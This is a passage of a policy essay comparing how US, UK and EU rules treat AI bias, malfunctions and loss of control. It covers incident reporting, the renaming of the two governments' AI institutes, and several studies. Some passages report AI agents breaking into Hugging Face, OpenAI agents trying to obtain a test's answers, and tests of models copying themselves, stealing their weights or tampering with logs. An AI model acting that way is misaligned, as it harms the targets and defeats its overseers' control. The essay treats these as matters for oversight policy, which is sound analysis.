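In California, the gap came mainly from SB 53's requirement that loss of control cause an injury. The law already lists loss of control as its own item, separate from theft and deception, and doesn't mention bias. Dividing the categories further would have changed nothing in July, because the item for loss of control would still have required an injury. Removing that requirement might have made the break-in reportable. The federal FRONTIER Act has almost the same list without the injury requirement, and under its wording OpenAI would have had to report the break-in if "loss of control" has its wider European meaning.

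The injury threshold is only part of the explanation. Without it, whether an incident must be reported would depend on the phrase "loss of control", which specialists define in incompatible ways. Arnold and Llerena argue that loss of control or deception should be enough to trigger a report, but that neither should be required, since both are hard to prove and an official may need the report to find out whether either occurred.

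Europe does put bias and malfunctions under one definition, but combining them made no difference in this case. The remaining harms in the definition would have fitted the break-in no better if legislators had moved infringements of fundamental rights to a separate article. The main disputes are about how severe the harm was and whether the Act applies to models still in testing. A lower threshold for harm or a better taxonomy would not settle the second dispute, because it concerns the Act's scope.

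Classification did affect how officials treated a security breach. California's emergency office described the event as a cybersecurity incident involving an AI company, and gave that as a reason OpenAI did not have to report it to the state. In Europe, the same description is the best argument that OpenAI was required to report it. The difference is that the European Code lists cybersecurity breaches, while SB 53 covers them only when they lead to something worse.

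The October definition has a lower threshold, so it would probably cover 20 visa forms that nobody processed as well as an attack by hundreds of agents. Officials who receive both reports need some way to tell which deserves an investigation. A lower threshold also does not help with failures that the developer has not noticed. Anthropic could not have reported the false tip to the Philadelphia police in July under any definition, because it did not learn of the tip until September.

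## What happened when governments took bias out of AI safety?

NIST, one of the three agencies that published the October practices, runs a centre that began as the US AI Safety Institute. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its institute in June. Both governments also moved away from treating discrimination as part of AI safety, so the two cases offer some evidence of what happens when officials separate bias from other failures. The evidence is rough because each country had also changed its government within the previous year.

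### Britain's old and new remits

The British institute's founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set four priorities for testing advanced models: capabilities that could help criminals and other attackers, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts included "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination". Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit, told MPs that he saw unacceptable bias as a safety risk, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

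The institute did test for bias. In one experiment, researchers invented profiles of teenagers with various hobbies, school interests and personalities (AI Safety Institute, 2024). They changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, then had a language model act as the teenager's friend and recommend a career. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, one model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%.

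The researchers also repeated an academic study of image generators using newer models. Picture quality had improved, but the stereotypes remained. Some models still produced mostly non-white faces when given the prompt "a poor white person".

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

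| | November 2023 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Part of a testing priority | Excluded as a focus |
| Loss of control | A testing priority | Missing from the press release, but in later ministerial statements |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | A testing priority | A priority |
| Crime | Cybercrime | A new team on fraud, child sexual abuse and other crimes |
| Persuasion | Part of a testing priority | Still a research subject |

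Kyle also said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he said the new name reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on". This was an exaggeration, since bias had been in the institute's formal remit and it had published results on it, but bias had never been central. As early as February 2024, the institute planned to concentrate its societal research on psychological effects and on how AI changes what people believe. When it and its American counterpart jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude in November 2024, they published results on biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, but none on bias.

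The renaming therefore ended a small programme and removed the mandate to expand it. The new remit still covered some present-day harms, such as fraud and child sexual abuse images. It also still allowed some societal research, and the AI Security Institute has since published a large study of how chatbots persuade people.

Loss of control could also have been dropped. All the examples in Kyle's announcement involved a human wrongdoer, and the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) compared this to ignoring an aeroplane's safety and worrying only about who the pilot is. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might also come "from the models themselves". *AI Security Institute*, Baroness Lloyd's (2025) ministerial answer to the House of Lords, included risks from autonomous systems in the institute's remit. The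 Center for AI Policy's fear about loss of control therefore proved largely unfounded. Its concern about ordinary malfunctions has more support, because Lloyd's list does not mention them. However, the institute's first grants under the new name did cover "protecting critical systems from failure".

### Washington's new meaning of bias

The American changes began with a revised research agreement. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent it to the outside organisations that worked with the US AI Safety Institute. In the previous version, NIST had encouraged them to help find and fix model behaviour that discriminated by sex, race, age or wealth. In the new one, it removed "AI fairness", "responsible AI" and "AI safety" from the skills it wanted, and asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

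This is a poor example of separating bias from AI safety because the term "AI safety" disappeared too. A government that removed fairness to protect safety research would have kept the word "safety".

In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called it "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CIO Dive quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre became industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems, according to NIST (2025). A presentation by NIST (2026) in March 2026 gave it five areas of focus:

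- spreading the use of AI through the American economy;
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
- supporting secure deployment;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

Neither bias nor loss of control is on that list.

President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, reintroduced bias to AI policy with a different meaning. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second rules out manipulating answers to favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. The order describes that ideology as including discrimination by race or sex, along with the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model might therefore break the rule by giving women worse career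 advice, or because its developer had used research into unconscious bias to correct that advice.

The order applies only to what the government buys, so it would not affect a private employer's hiring software. It mainly concerns a model's political slant, whereas the British institute's career test measured whether a model treated two people differently. CAISI has tested for slant, and in September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The US government therefore continued to test for a kind of "bias" other than discrimination.

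A further order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, followed on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which legislators have since replaced, as a law that might force models to produce false results. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but this one set federal lawyers against Colorado, the state that had gone furthest in regulating biased AI.

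### Did work on loss of control grow?

Britain's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has grown, although the figures cover all its work. It had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and over 30 by its next progress report. It now has more than 100 technical staff. The government's 2025 spending plans allocated it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026.

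Some of the new work was clearly about loss of control. In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power and stealing its own weights. That July it announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million backed by several governments and companies for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes an earlier £5 million programme whose subjects included human oversight of autonomous systems. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records the government telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that it was "supporting" alignment "in particular".

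However, much of this growth was under way before the institute dropped bias. In February 2024 it already planned to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year. It had also promised detailed tests of autonomous replication, so RepliBench fulfilled a plan made under the old remit. The later funding probably has another cause, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links it to growing concern after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents during testing.

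The American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. That implies a British budget of about $80 million (£60 million) a year, which would match £240 million spread over four years. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by the company Granted AI, gives the same American figure for 2024 and 2025. If that is correct, dropping fairness brought the centre no extra money.

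The centre also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since then. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

The centre still publishes some work. It helped write the October practices on control incidents, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives a person attempting a task. In October the company Scale published a test of chemistry risks from a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The acronym in that headline has an extra "S" because the centre was renamed a second time, to the Center for Advancing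 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Loss of control was not among the centre's areas of focus in March 2026, but by October the centre was defining it for the whole industry. The Hugging Face break-in explains this change better than the removal of fairness from a research agreement 19 months earlier.

### Who took up bias instead?

Kyle told Parliament that his department was dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance (methods for checking that systems are trustworthy) and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for projects to reduce discrimination by AI. The competition opened in October 2023 with up to £400,000 of government money. The institute's £240 million is 600 times as much, though this somewhat overstates the difference because the institute's budget covers several years and many subjects. The competition was already more than a year old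 when Kyle cited it, so it was not a replacement for the bias work he was ending.

British ministers also argued more generally, in a July 2025 reply to an MP, *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025), that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. For hiring software, those regulators are mainly the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission.

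In November 2024 the data protection regulator published audits of companies that sell AI recruitment tools. Some tools let employers filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's sex or ethnicity from their names. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations. The audits came out three months before the institute was renamed, so they show that another part of government was already working on bias, but not that this work expanded afterwards.

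The equality commission has had a budget of about £17 million a year to cover every kind of discrimination in workplaces, schools, shops and public services. It would struggle to hire people who can test frontier models, and it isn't known to have the kind of early access that developers give the AI Security Institute. Regulators can examine a hiring product once employers use it, but the career test examined a general-purpose model that thousands of products might be built on, and no regulator has an obvious duty to repeat that test.

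The 2023 remit named the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, as an outside source of existing work on societal impacts. In July 2025 the technology secretary proposed shifting the institute's focus too, towards national security, defence and sovereign capability, Lloyd told the Lords (*Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was the federal body best placed to take over work on AI bias, but it cut back instead. It took its guidance on AI and hiring offline in January 2025. In April, an executive order required federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, which concern neutral-looking practices that disadvantage a group and don't require proof of intent. Biased software often works this way. In September, the commission told staff to close its pending disparate impact cases, according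 to the Associated Press.

Private lawsuits remain possible. Derek Mobley says Workday's screening software rejected him because of his age, and in May 2025 a federal judge in California let him notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join his case. The case could reveal a pattern that no single applicant could see, but it depended on Mobley suspecting the software and finding lawyers willing to spend years on his claim, which began in 2023.

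### Protection or abandonment?

Supporters of a narrower remit can argue that it helped technical testing survive. The Center for AI Policy wrote that some people had come to associate "AI safety" with emotional harm, which it called a highly partisan issue. The American institute could easily have closed, since it was created under Biden and Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI soon after taking office, as Quinn recounts for the news site Digit. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, credits bipartisan support for the survival of the institute's core mission under a new name. In June 2026 a House committee approved a Republican's bill to give the centre a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

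The centre survived, but it was still subject to politics. In October 2026 the White House planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others hoped the move would bring more prominence and money. This dispute concerns hacking and biological weapons, and it would have arisen whether or not anyone was still testing for fairness. There is even less evidence from Britain, where nobody has shown that the institute's few bias studies had put its other work at risk.

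The opposing view is that governments abandoned work on bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" by the British change. UKTN (2025) reported that Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change disappointing and a downgrading of ethical standards. Carvao (2025) saw the American renaming as a shift from public accountability towards speed and global competition.

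The critics are right on the narrow question of government testing. Britain stopped a line of work that had produced a striking result, and no other public body has visibly picked it up. Their argument is weaker if they blame the new categories for everything that followed. The Trump administration opposed disparate impact cases in general, including those unrelated to AI, and would presumably have done so even if the institute had kept its name. British regulators have had small budgets and broad duties since long before the AI Security Institute existed.

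The two countries' results also differ too much for the category change to explain them. Both institutes lost their fairness work within a few months of each other. The British institute now has more than 100 technical staff and is due to receive another £120 million, while the American one has $10 million a year and no permanent director.

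## Does merging the three distort oversight priorities?

Britain and the United States took bias out of their AI institutes' work without first showing that it had got in the way of anything. People who want officials to keep the failures apart make at least five separate claims about what goes wrong otherwise:

- Frequent, mild events outweigh rare, severe ones in the totals.
- Attention to one failure takes attention away from another.
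- A broad label lets developers present ordinary technical progress as safety.
- Officials apply a remedy for one failure to a different one.
- A political dispute over one failure discredits work on all of them.

Anyone can check the claim about totals with arithmetic. The other claims are about how people, companies and institutions behave, and the evidence on them is uneven.

### Counting and weighing

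Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 reports in a year, divided as follows.

| Invented example | Malfunction | Bias | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 690 | 300 | 10 |
| Severity level of each, from 1 to 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Harm from each | $50,000 | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Incidents × level | 690 | 600 | 40 |
| Incidents × harm | $34.5 million | $60 million | $200 million |

Malfunctions account for the most reports and loss of control for the fewest, at 1%. The order reverses when the three categories are ranked by total harm, with loss of control causing about 68% of it. A regulator who assigned investigators in proportion to the number of reports would put 1% of them on the most harmful category.

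Multiplying by the severity level doesn't fix this. Level 4 counts for only four times as much as level 1, but in this example the harm is 400 times as great. Real severity scales also have very uneven steps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gave 272 experts a scale on which a "substantial" financial loss starts at $1 million and a "catastrophic" one at $100 billion. Averaging such levels can hide most of the difference between minor and disastrous harms.

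Weighting by harm has its own problems. The loss-of-control total depends on ten events, and if each had cost $2 million instead of $20 million, that column would come last. The bias column depends on the price the regulator puts on an unlawfully lost job interview. Counting only lost wages would leave out the humiliation and the effect on other women who hear about it and don't apply.

The table also leaves out disasters that haven't happened yet. The usual way to include them is to multiply the harm by its probability, and Saeri and colleagues cite an international risk management standard, ISO 31000, that recommends this. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe would add $1 billion of expected harm, more than three times all the harm in the table. At one in a million, it would add only $1 million. A regulator can't determine from past incidents which probability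 is right.

Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as before. That put it at or near the top of the 24 risks by expected severity. Saeri and colleagues caution that such figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The dangerous-capabilities category also covers harm from criminals, misaligned systems and ordinary failures, so a regulator could not tell from the ranking which kind of specialist to hire.

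The evidence therefore supports the claim that counts can mislead. It is less clear that merging the categories causes the problem, because counts can also mislead within a single category. Elaine Herzberg's death and a misread name at a graduation ceremony each count as one malfunction. There is also no good evidence that any regulator has set its budget by raw counts, which would be unwise because the databases miss some kinds of failure more often than others.

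### Do warnings of extinction distract people from bias?

The most familiar of the five claims is that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from harms that are already happening. Critics such as Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued this in 2023. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants.

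All three studies took place in 2024. The February study had 3,000 American participants, the May study had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June study had 4,800 Americans. In each study, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would see different content in the same tone.

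Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table gives the average effect of reading the existential headlines.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not reported | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not reported | +0.12 |
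| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. They had registered 69 in advance, so without the correction a few would probably have looked significant by chance.

Distraction would appear as negative numbers in the last three rows, which contain only one. In May, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05, so the result shouldn't be dismissed. But the larger June study, which was not an exact repeat, found no such drop. It had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement, whereas participants in May rated one of each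 type.

The article's title is a stronger claim than the finding in its results section, where Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. That finding is a fair summary of the data, since every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and no repeated result suggests that the headlines made people care less about immediate harms. Still, reading five headlines once is a weak substitute for years of news coverage, and the experiments took place two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

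*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, overstates the study's finding. It calls the finding "rather definitive" and suggests that existential warnings clearly increase concern about immediate harms, but only the February result for capability supports that claim after the correction. A commenter pointed out that the opposite effect, in which talk of bias makes people worry less about extinction, would need its own research.

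No direct replication seems to have appeared. In a related study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they did not measure whether one worry displaced another. Still, the claim that warnings of extinction distract the public is unsupported, and if few people respond to those warnings, they are unlikely to be drawing much concern away from other risks.

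### What officials pay attention to

People can worry about two problems at once more easily than a committee can hold hearings on both at the same time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that Hoes and Gilardi's finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on official attention to AI risks. It covers 684 federal documents about AI, including bills that never passed, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model judged whether each document mentioned a given risk and whether it described specific measures against it.

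| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 32 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |

Ordinary malfunctions get the most mentions by far. Discrimination appears in more than twice as many documents as AI that pursues its own goals, the nearest match for loss of control. However, dangerous capabilities, which can also contribute to loss of control, appear in more documents than discrimination.

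State legislators paid even less attention to loss of control. According to *Regulating AI* (2026), 61% of reports by state committees on AI highlighted discrimination and toxic content, and none discussed AI pursuing its own goals. Press coverage had a similar emphasis. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential risks in 6.7% of a sample of North American news articles about AI, and risks to legal and other rights in 32.9%. Fear of rogue AI probably wasn't crowding out other concerns in those years.

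But these snapshots can't show crowding out, which happens over time. To detect it, researchers would have to follow the same agencies for several years and see whether time or money for one failure fell as the other's rose. They would also need to include the Hugging Face break-in, which came six months after Hung and colleagues' cut-off date. The documents in that study also exclude general laws, such as those against employment discrimination, so the table understates what the government can do about bias.

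The largest mismatch that Hung and colleagues found was between industries. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave finance and insurance a median rating of "extremely vulnerable" for 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 of the 684 documents mention that sector. Existing financial regulation may cover some of the gap, but an official who worried only about the balance between bias and loss of control could miss the mismatch.

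The Bletchley summit, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the European Code of Practice all shortened their lists of priorities, and bias lost its place each time. These cases suggest that concerns compete when an agenda is limited, and that a broader remit had kept bias on the list.

Other evidence suggests that concern about extinction doesn't crowd out concern about bias. President Biden's order of October 2023 dealt with discrimination at length, even though it came five months after leading scientists and executives publicly warned of extinction. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. One foundation's grants can't settle the matter, but a funder distracted by extinction would be unlikely to increase its support this way.

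Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, publicly withdrew it after the experiments appeared, though he said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. The LessWrong post quotes him distinguishing between distracting individuals and distracting the coalitions that influence policy. He thought neither had happened, and that AI ethics and AI safety campaigners had benefited from each other "despite their general unwillingness to work together". His judgement deserves some weight because it goes against his earlier position. However, the distraction claim remains untested for agencies and their budgets.

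### Ordinary progress with a safety label

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting improvements in a model's general abilities as advances in safety. To see how easily this could happen, the paper checks whether models that are simply more capable also score better on safety tests.

Ren and colleagues began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They combined the 12 scores into one using principal component analysis, a statistical method that weights the scores to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, in this case about 71%. They then ranked the models by this capability score and by each safety test, adjusted so that a higher score meant a safer model, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means an identical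 order, zero means no relation, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

| Safety test | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Supervision of systems that know more than people | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
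| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The 12 ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA looks much like another ability test. A developer could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model, without working on honesty, and then announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined had this weakness.

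Ren and colleagues also report that Google DeepMind used such a test, the control questions in the bias benchmark BBQ, as a measure of safety. The answers to these questions are clear from the text, and scores on them mostly reflect reading ability, with a correlation of 76.8%. The BBQ paper instead presented them as a comparison for the ambiguous questions.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that a vague label makes safetywashing possible, at least for models available in 2024. Ren and colleagues did not measure how often developers do it or whether it has misled a regulator. Calling a capability improvement a safety improvement can also be accurate. A car that recognises pedestrians more reliably is safer, whatever its makers intended, and Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents.

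The results don't support removing bias from the definition. Scores on most of the bias tests were hard to improve just by building a more capable model. The tests most open to abuse concerned truthfulness, alignment and supervision, which would still count as safety under a narrow definition. Dropping bias would leave developers with tests that are, on average, easier to pass without any special effort.

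### Remedies that do not transfer

The same correlations are a reason not to rely on one remedy. A company that responds to malfunctions by switching to a more capable model might expect fewer false answers, but it should not count on less discrimination, and the new model may know more about weapons. Ren and colleagues also used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games that measures power-seeking and harmful conduct. More capable models tended to do slightly worse on it, so switching to one might not reduce the risk of loss of control, and might even increase it.

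The injury requirement in California's SB 53 makes some sense for accidents but little for loss of control, which officials need to learn about before anyone gets hurt. Merging the categories didn't cause this mismatch, because SB 53 already lists loss of control separately.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is a better example of the alleged problem, because its testing programme suits only some of the incidents on its mixed list. But the bill has not become law, so no official has yet misapplied the tests. Mismatched remedies are a real problem, but no one has tested whether merging the three categories causes them.

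### Does one controversy discredit the rest?

Albergotti's 2024 article describes a worry that conservatives would come to see all AI safety work as "woke AI". Someone who attended the advisory committee's panel on AI safety told him that the broad definition combined inherently political subjects, such as content moderation, with less political ones, such as preventing biological weapons. Google's Gemini had recently produced images of America's founding fathers as Black, and advocates feared that such episodes hurt the whole AI safety movement.

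This prediction fits what happened in 2025, when NIST removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the same research agreement. According to the LessWrong post, arguments over ethics had made "safety" an unacceptable word to the Trump administration and many in Congress, even though the same people would discuss extinction seriously once someone explained it. The writer clearly cares more about extinction than about bias, and gives no names or figures.

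There is better evidence that bias is the more partisan subject. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared American outlets with different political leanings using a chi-square statistic, which grows as coverage varies more with an outlet's politics. The statistic was about 117 for discrimination and toxic content, but only 17 for failures and limitations of AI systems. Right-leaning outlets did write about AI that might cause extinction or "loss of control over human civilization". A conservative official who distrusts work on fairness might therefore still support work on loss of control, which is a practical argument for separate names.

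None of this shows that hostility spreads from one subject to the other. Researchers could test this by showing some participants a story about a row over a biased image generator, then asking all of them whether they support rules for AI agents that break into computers. Neither Albergotti nor the LessWrong post cites such an experiment, so the claim is plausible but untested.

Even if the "woke AI" label discredited the whole field, senators of both parties still demanded answers about the Hugging Face break-in, and federal agencies still defined a control incident. The label may have discredited the word "safety" more than the problem itself. Existential-risk work can also hurt the reputation of other AI research. Fearnley and Habli describe researchers on safe and responsible AI who don't want to be associated with the movements behind existential-risk work, such as longtermism, which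 gives great moral weight to the distant future.

### The case for a shared category

The best argument for keeping the failures together is that they can have the same cause. Amazon wanted good engineers, but trained its software on the résumés of past applicants. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, and its agents tried to get the test's answers. In each case the system optimized a measurable stand-in for what its makers wanted. An inspector who asked what else the stand-in might reward could have anticipated both problems. If the inspectors for hiring tools and for agents work in different agencies and never compare cases, each may have to discover this alone.

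Oversight of the three could also use some of the same tools. Fearnley and Habli discuss the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The idea began in Britain's nuclear industry more than sixty years ago and is now established practice in sectors such as transport and energy. Most safety cases concern physical harm, and one of that kind would be nearly useless for hiring software, which seldom injures anyone.

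Fearnley and Habli think a broader concept of safety would improve these documents. Developers would have to state which harms they had considered, whom they had protected and why they had put some risks ahead of others. That would make a merged category clearer, but only if regulators required this detail. Otherwise, a company could write "safe" without specifying which harms it meant.

Fearnley and Habli identify another benefit, a better view of how risks interact. Suppose a company installs software to stop its AI agents from exceeding their permissions, and the software wrongly blocks requests in one dialect more often than in others. The company has reduced the risk of losing control but introduced discrimination. Conversely, a company might give an agent access to employees' ethnicity to check it for bias, which would make a later leak more harmful. A regulator responsible for only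 one of these failures could approve either change without noticing the problem it creates.

The argument about coalitions is harder to judge. Narayanan thinks the two camps have helped each other, whereas Fearnley and Habli describe a "fractious atmosphere" in which researchers dispute who belongs in the field. Both may be right, since groups can push governments in compatible directions while disliking each other. But then the shared label has contributed little to their success.

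### The workplace comparison

Fearnley and Habli's main practical worry is that a broad definition of safety would give oversight bodies too much to do. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who said after the Bletchley summit that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". They also cite Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American agency that protects workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers, check that companies' products are safe and cut carbon emissions. He argues that no organisation could do all of that well.

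Albergotti is right that the problems require different expertise, since few people can tell both whether an agent has tampered with its logs and whether a selection rate is unlawful. But he uses the comparison, which is about dividing work between agencies, to argue against a shared term. A government can divide the work and still use a shared term, as the European Union does with "serious incidents".

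OSHA can also safely leave discrimination to another agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. No other body has clearly taken over the British institute's bias tests. Moving a problem out of one agency's remit helps only if another agency has the duty, money and access to handle it.

OSHA is broader than the comparison implies. It also protects employees from retaliation when they report pollution, unsafe consumer products or securities fraud, because investigating retaliation takes much the same skills whatever the employee reported. An AI regulator could likewise use one procedure for all three failures and call in specialists to judge the substance of each case.

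A workplace comparison also leaves out how often different AI products share a model. A company might use the same model to rank job applicants and to run an agent with access to its payroll. Two regulators would then need the same developer's cooperation, and perhaps the same records. Fearnley and Habli favour keeping some distinctions, even imperfect ones, because the distinctions help to decide who is responsible and which methods to use. Regulators could keep those distinctions and still have a common point of contact.

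### Misalignment as an ordinary risk

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than a shared reporting procedure in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They analyse misalignment, accidents, misuse and arms races together as risks of a technology comparable to electricity or the internet. They think people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, which broadly means limiting damage and recovering from it, and they want governments to prioritise reducing uncertainty.

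One of their examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. A circuit breaker works whether a program is faulty, malicious or beyond its owner's control, so nobody has to classify the failure first. Restricting an AI agent's permissions has some of the same advantage. Neither would help an applicant whom Amazon's hiring tool marked down, because a biased program can screen résumés without causing any sudden change.

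Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures designed for a superintelligence that is hard to control would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In that case, they expect its main harms to resemble those of earlier technologies, including inequality. This distortion would come from a mistaken forecast, so it could occur even if officials kept every category separate.

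The Hugging Face break-in supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Ordinary precautions, such as a properly sealed test environment and a team that understood the warning signs in May, might have prevented it. But they also wrote that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment, not development, and this attack came mostly from an unreleased prototype. A policy that treated loss of control like any other product risk, and so applied only once the product was on sale, would have started too late.

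## What kind of incident report would serve all three?

If one office took reports of every kind of AI failure, its form would have to work for a biased hiring tool, a fatal crash and an agent that breaks into another company. The form's designers would first have to decide whether companies choose one category from a list or answer several independent questions.

A form that lets the reporter choose only one of bias, malfunction and loss of control is quick to fill in, and its totals add up to the number of reports. But an incident can involve more than one of these, and the reporter then has to leave something out. Separate fields let the reporter record the cause, the harm, its severity, the stage of development, the system's autonomy and the confidence in each answer. The totals can then overlap. If 60 of 100 reports describe malfunctions and 50 describe a loss of control, at least ten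 describe both, so adding the two figures would overstate the number of incidents.

### One event in several fields

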